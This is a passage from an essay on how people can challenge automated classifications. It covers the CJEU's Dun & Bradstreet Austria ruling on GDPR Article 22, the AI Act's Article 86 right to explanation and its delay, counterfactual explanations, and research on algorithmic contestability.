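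Of the 8,254 people whose data were used to develop the 2009 kidney function equation, about 350 were listed as Hispanic and only 100 as Asian, and the equation grouped both with white people. A test that compares "Black" with "non-Black" patients could therefore find no gap and still miss a large error for Asian patients.

*Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) argues that a system that ignores race will reproduce the inequality already in its data, while a system that uses race has to rely on categories that societies created as unequal ranks. The kidney equation suggests a partial answer, which is to leave race out of each patient's calculation but still record it to check the results. CKD-EPI could report that the 2021 equation errs in opposite directions for Black and non-Black participants only because it knew who was in each group.

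People who object to institutions sorting people by race will not like this arrangement, and it may not last. Nancy Lapid of Reuters reports recent efforts to stop collecting race and ethnicity data in the US Renal Data System, the national registry of kidney disease. Khazanchi and colleagues warn that this would make it much harder to see whether Black patients still get transplants later than others.

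## What European law lets a classified person see and challenge

Critics of the kidney equation could look it up and calculate its effect on a patient. Most people scored by a company or public body can't do that, because the formula is secret. European Union law gives them some rights to learn how a system classified them and to object. The main ones are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the AI Act has added another.

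### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her a poor risk. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that anything more than it had already told her was a trade secret.

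It had sent her only a score and a statement that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit, so the explanation did not fit the refusal.

In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled for CK, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. She challenged that decision too. Vienna's administrative court then appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose at least:

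- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value it gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether the GDPR entitled her to all this. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

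### When a score counts as a decision

The rights CK relied on apply to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects someone to a similar degree. Article 22 of the GDPR forbids such decisions unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is allowed because of a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions has to provide its own safeguards.

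Dun & Bradstreet had only calculated a score, and the phone operator had refused the contract. If the score did not count as a decision, only the operator would have to give an explanation, and it might not know how the score was calculated. The Court of Justice had closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

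This test depends on how people use a score. At Denmark's benefits agency, caseworkers decide whether to stop a payment, and the control team drops many of the cases the fraud models select, which suggests the staff do not simply follow the models. A court might also doubt that opening an investigation affects someone as seriously as a refusal does, so Danish pensioners could find Article 22 harder to use than CK did.

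### What an explanation has to contain

The judges held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. They began with the word "meaningful", which the official translations of the GDPR render differently. The Dutch word means useful and the Romanian word means relevant, while the German word can mean either intelligible or informative. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to be both relevant and easy to understand.

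The judges reasoned that people can't usefully contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. A company therefore can't meet its duty by "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula", or by describing every step of the calculation. CK would not be able to tell from a formula with 40 inputs which of them had lost her the contract. The company has to tell her in plain language which of her data it used and how, even if the system is complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

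Under the ruling, CK has no automatic right to the full formula, but she can obtain the credit profile that the operator received. If it differs from the one the company sent her, the company has to explain the difference.

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU held that a state cannot decide this in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores.

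This is a sensible compromise for checking whether a company is telling the truth. It is less useful to someone who wants to challenge the rule itself, because a judge may read the formula and still withhold most of it from her. The process is also slow. CK had waited more than five years since her first court victory, and the case then went back to Vienna. The American grant holders, who also needed a court to get their documents, could read the reason for their label after about eleven months.

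### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some people whom Article 22 leaves out, because it also applies when a human makes the final decision with a model's help. They can ask the deployer to explain the model's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, the model's supplier doesn't have to answer these requests but must give the deployer the information needed to answer them.

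The right covers only the "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used as safety components in infrastructure such as roads and electricity. The list includes systems for assessing credit, choosing job applicants, admitting students and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. It probably doesn't include a tool for sorting humanities grants. It is debatable whether the list covers a model that only selects benefit recipients for investigation.

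Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Shortly before that date, EU legislators adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It delayed the main duties for high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. The delay covers three sections of the Act's third chapter, while Article 86 is in the ninth.

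The right to an explanation under Article 86 formally applies already, but it may be of little use until late 2027. The rule that makes a system "high-risk" is in one of the delayed sections, so a deployer can argue that no system yet counts as high-risk under the Annex III list. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list, which is already in the Act and outside the delayed chapter. The deployer's argument seems slightly better, because the list takes its legal effect from the delayed rule, but a court would have to settle the question.

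The delay also covers two duties that would make the right easier to use. Suppliers do not yet have to provide the instructions a deployer would need to write an explanation. Deployers do not yet have to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide their case, and people who don't know about the system are unlikely to ask about it.

The high-risk rules will apply to a system already in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must make their older systems comply by August 2030 even without such a change, but a bank that doesn't significantly change its old model might never have to comply.

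Article 22 may change too. In a separate proposal, the European Commission sought to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels. In March, the digital rights network EDRi reported that the first draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the rewrite (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The governments agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until they finish, the existing Article 22 remains the law.

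### "With 200 euros more income you would have passed"

The kind of explanation the judges suggested to the Vienna court is called a counterfactual explanation. It tells people what would have had to be different about them for the system to reach another result. A company can produce one by changing the inputs and running the model again, without revealing how the model works.

Suppose a phone company gives applicants one point for every €100 of monthly income and three points for every year at their current address, and accepts anyone with at least 30 points. An applicant who earns €1,900 a month and has lived at her address for three years gets 19 + 9 = 28 points, so the company refuses her. She would have passed with €200 more monthly income (30 points) or one more year at her address (31 points).

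Both statements are true, and the company can choose which to give her. If it mentions only her income, she won't learn that her address counted. If it mentions the address, she may notice that the company recorded the wrong moving date and that she has lived there for four years. She will then win if she argues that the company misapplied its own rule.

Now suppose the company built the rule to predict who will pay every bill within 30 days. The applicant's employer pays her irregularly, so she expects to pay some bills after 40 days, with the late fee. She thinks someone who always pays in full is creditworthy. She is challenging the category, and no counterfactual of this kind can express her challenge, because it changes facts about the applicant but not the company's definition of creditworthiness. To find out how she would have fared under her own definition, the company would have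 to relabel its past customers and train another model.

### "Correct" by the decision maker's standards

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what evidence should oblige a decision maker to reverse a decision. They distinguish contestability from recourse. Someone who contests a decision says that it was wrong, while someone seeking recourse accepts it and wants to know how to get a better one next time, for instance by earning more.

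Saying that a decision is wrong requires a definition of "correct", and they offer two:

- A decision is normatively correct if it matches the fact that the decision maker cares about. If y is 1 for an applicant who will repay and 0 for one who won't, the correct decision is simply y.
- A decision is epistemically correct if it follows from the evidence. If p(x) is the true probability that a person with features x will repay, and τ is the lender's threshold, the correct decision is to accept when p(x) is greater than τ.

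The actual decision can differ from both, because the lender has only a model's estimate of p and a file that may contain mistakes. In both definitions, the decision maker chooses y and τ. Freiesleben and colleagues call these choices "ethical" only in the sense that the decision maker is committed to them, whether or not they are morally justified. They set aside objections to the choices themselves, such as a student's objection that schools should not punish the use of AI in exams.

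The applicant who pays after 40 days has a y of 0, so the company was right by its own standard to refuse her, and she has nothing to contest. The family of six also has nothing to contest if the city cares only about homes crowded with parents and children.

Defining correctness this way is practical because most disputes never reach a court. The person has to persuade the decision maker, and an argument based on the decision maker's own principles is more likely to succeed. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could support such an argument.

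The first is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a lender trains 100 models by the same method, varying only choices such as the random starting numbers. If 30 would accept the applicant and 70 would refuse her, at least 30 are wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. A model picked at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This would not help with the city's two models of "household". They disagree about 16 homes because they have different targets, so their disagreement is not evidence that either is wrong.

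The second kind is wrong data, as with the moving date. The third is evidence that the model didn't use. A student whose work is flagged by a cheating detector might produce handwritten notes and early drafts. This kind can do more than the others because it can expose a bad proxy. When American hospitals used care costs as a proxy for care needs, a patient could have accepted the hospital's aim of helping the sickest and used medical records to show that the model had missed their illness. That would have corrected the patient's own case, but the model would still have used costs as the target for everyone else.

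Freiesleben and colleagues are sceptical of counterfactuals. If two nearly identical applicants get opposite results, there may be a mistake in some similar case, but the decision in question may still be right. A lender can properly refuse someone aged 17 and accept a similar person aged 18. They say the GDPR arguably already gives people better tools, including testing the model with other inputs and submitting new evidence. Their reading is generous, because the judges in CK's case required an intelligible explanation but did not say that she could run the model herself.

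### A narrower right, with one exception

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. The information need only show a possibility of error serious enough to trigger a review. They distinguish contestability from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. They argue that the choice of target variable is a matter of justification because it affects everyone the model scores, and because experts need different information to assess it than a rejected applicant does.

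Other researchers define contestability more broadly, to include objections to illegitimate or unjust systems. Huang and Grote think keeping such objections separate from contestability helps when deciding what sort of explanation or safeguard to build. That seems right, but a right to contest, as they define it, would not let a person challenge the category itself. They expect public institutions to justify their rules by principles that citizens could share, but they do not describe how a citizen who rejects the justification could make an institution reconsider.

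They make an exception for discrimination. Suppose an employer tells a rejected applicant, Kenji, that he would have got the job with one more year of experience. If he would also have got it had he been white, he can contest the decision on that basis, even if the extra year of experience would have been the smaller change. His complaint does not depend on the employer's own standards, because the law forbids the employer to use race in this way.

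But Kenji has to discover the second counterfactual, and the employer has good reason to give him only the first. Traits can also matter in combination. A model might reject an Asian woman whom it would also reject as a white woman or an Asian man, but accept as a white man. Three yes-or-no traits give 7 combinations to check, and ten give 1,023. Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to put several questions of their own to the model, with help from a caseworker who knows the system. The number of questions would need a limit, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data.

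Some critics would abandon individual explanations because such explanations cost too much and few people can use them. One proposal would have independent institutions check models on everyone's behalf, as regulators do with medicines. Huang and Grote reply that this would leave individuals no part in decisions about their own lives. Their reply is strong when the data are wrong, since the applicant is the person who knows facts such as when she moved. It is weaker when a definition is disputed, since an institution could examine the definition for everyone at once.

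### Routes that can reach the category

The rights to explanation can still help a person challenge the category by revealing that it exists. In its letters, Copenhagen tells benefit recipients only that "certain criteria" led to their selection. A recipient who learned that an unusual household was one of those criteria would at least know what to object to. A deployer that uses a language model with an undefined term may be unable to give such an explanation, because none of its staff know which principles the model "actually applied". If the GDPR covers the decision, the deployer therefore has a good legal reason to define the term.

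To get the category changed, the person needs other law.

| Route | Who can start it | When it can reach the category | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination law | The person affected, and in some countries an equality body | The category puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason | It usually requires figures for each group |
| Judicial review | Someone affected by a public body's decision | The body had no power to adopt the category, or it conflicts with a higher law | It rarely covers private companies |
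| Regulators | The regulator, often after a complaint | The category breaks a law the regulator enforces | The regulator sets its own priorities |
| Collective actions | An approved organisation or a group of claimants | On the same grounds as an individual claim | It adds evidence and money, but no new grounds |
| Audits | Usually the deployer or a public auditor | Whenever the auditor's instructions include it | The auditor can usually only recommend |

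Discrimination law is probably the best route for the family of six. Suppose 50 of the city's 200 old applications came from families of migrant origin, and the parents-and-children rule denies the grant to 16 families, 12 of them among those 50. The rule excludes 24% of the migrant families and under 3% of the others. A court could treat this as indirect discrimination by ethnic origin and ask the city to show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The city might answer that it wants each couple to have a home of its own. The court could reject the rule without deciding what a household is. But this argument would fail if the 16 families had nothing in common except living with grandparents, however badly the rule fitted their lives.

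The figures are often missing. Amnesty could not test the Danish models for this kind of effect because the agency held no suitable data. The Digital Omnibus now allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect bias, but it does not require them to check for it. It also lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain documents about AI systems through the authorities that supervise those systems. Many of those documents will not exist until the duties for high-risk systems begin.

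Judicial review suits a different complaint, that an agency has exceeded its legal powers. The American humanities grant holders won partly because Congress had given DOGE no power over the grants. A Danish pensioner might argue that Parliament made payments depend on being single and never authorised officials to investigate people for living unusually. The agency would reply that it needs some way to choose its cases and that nobody loses a benefit merely for being unusual, which is a good defence if its investigators keep an open mind.

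Regulators can act on a whole industry. After CK's case, the Austrian Datenschutzbehörde (2025), the country's data protection authority, wrote to the trade body for financial services about people's right to information on credit scoring. That letter may help future customers more than hundreds of separate requests would. But it was about what companies have to disclose, and a data protection authority has no general mandate to decide who deserves credit. Auditors have more freedom to question a definition. They could show the city which homes lose the grant under its definition, but the city could still keep its rule.

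### Why a hearing may be the wrong place to change a rule

It may be right that one person's appeal cannot change a category that a legislature has chosen. An appeals officer hears only from the family that appeals. If the officer accepts the wider definition for the family of six alone, the other 15 homes get worse treatment because they did not appeal. People with time, confidence and good legal advice would also win exceptions more often than others. A legislature can change the rule for everyone and raise the budget to pay for it.

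EU law partly reflects this view. Article 22 lets national legislatures authorise fully automated decisions if they provide safeguards. Legislators also chose which inferences to forbid when they banned guessing a person's sexual orientation from their face.

But the argument applies only to what a legislature has decided. It does not cover the Danish data scientists' idea of a suspicious record or the phone company's 30-day definition of a reliable customer. The company can't claim a mandate from voters, but it can defend its definition on grounds of business freedom, since customers owe it the money.

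Legislatures also have to respect higher law. Austria's legislature openly chose its rule on trade secrets, but Austrian courts can no longer apply it as a general bar because a customer who wanted a €10 phone contract kept asking for an explanation. Her persistence changed what companies may keep secret, but Dun & Bradstreet can still define creditworthiness as it did before.
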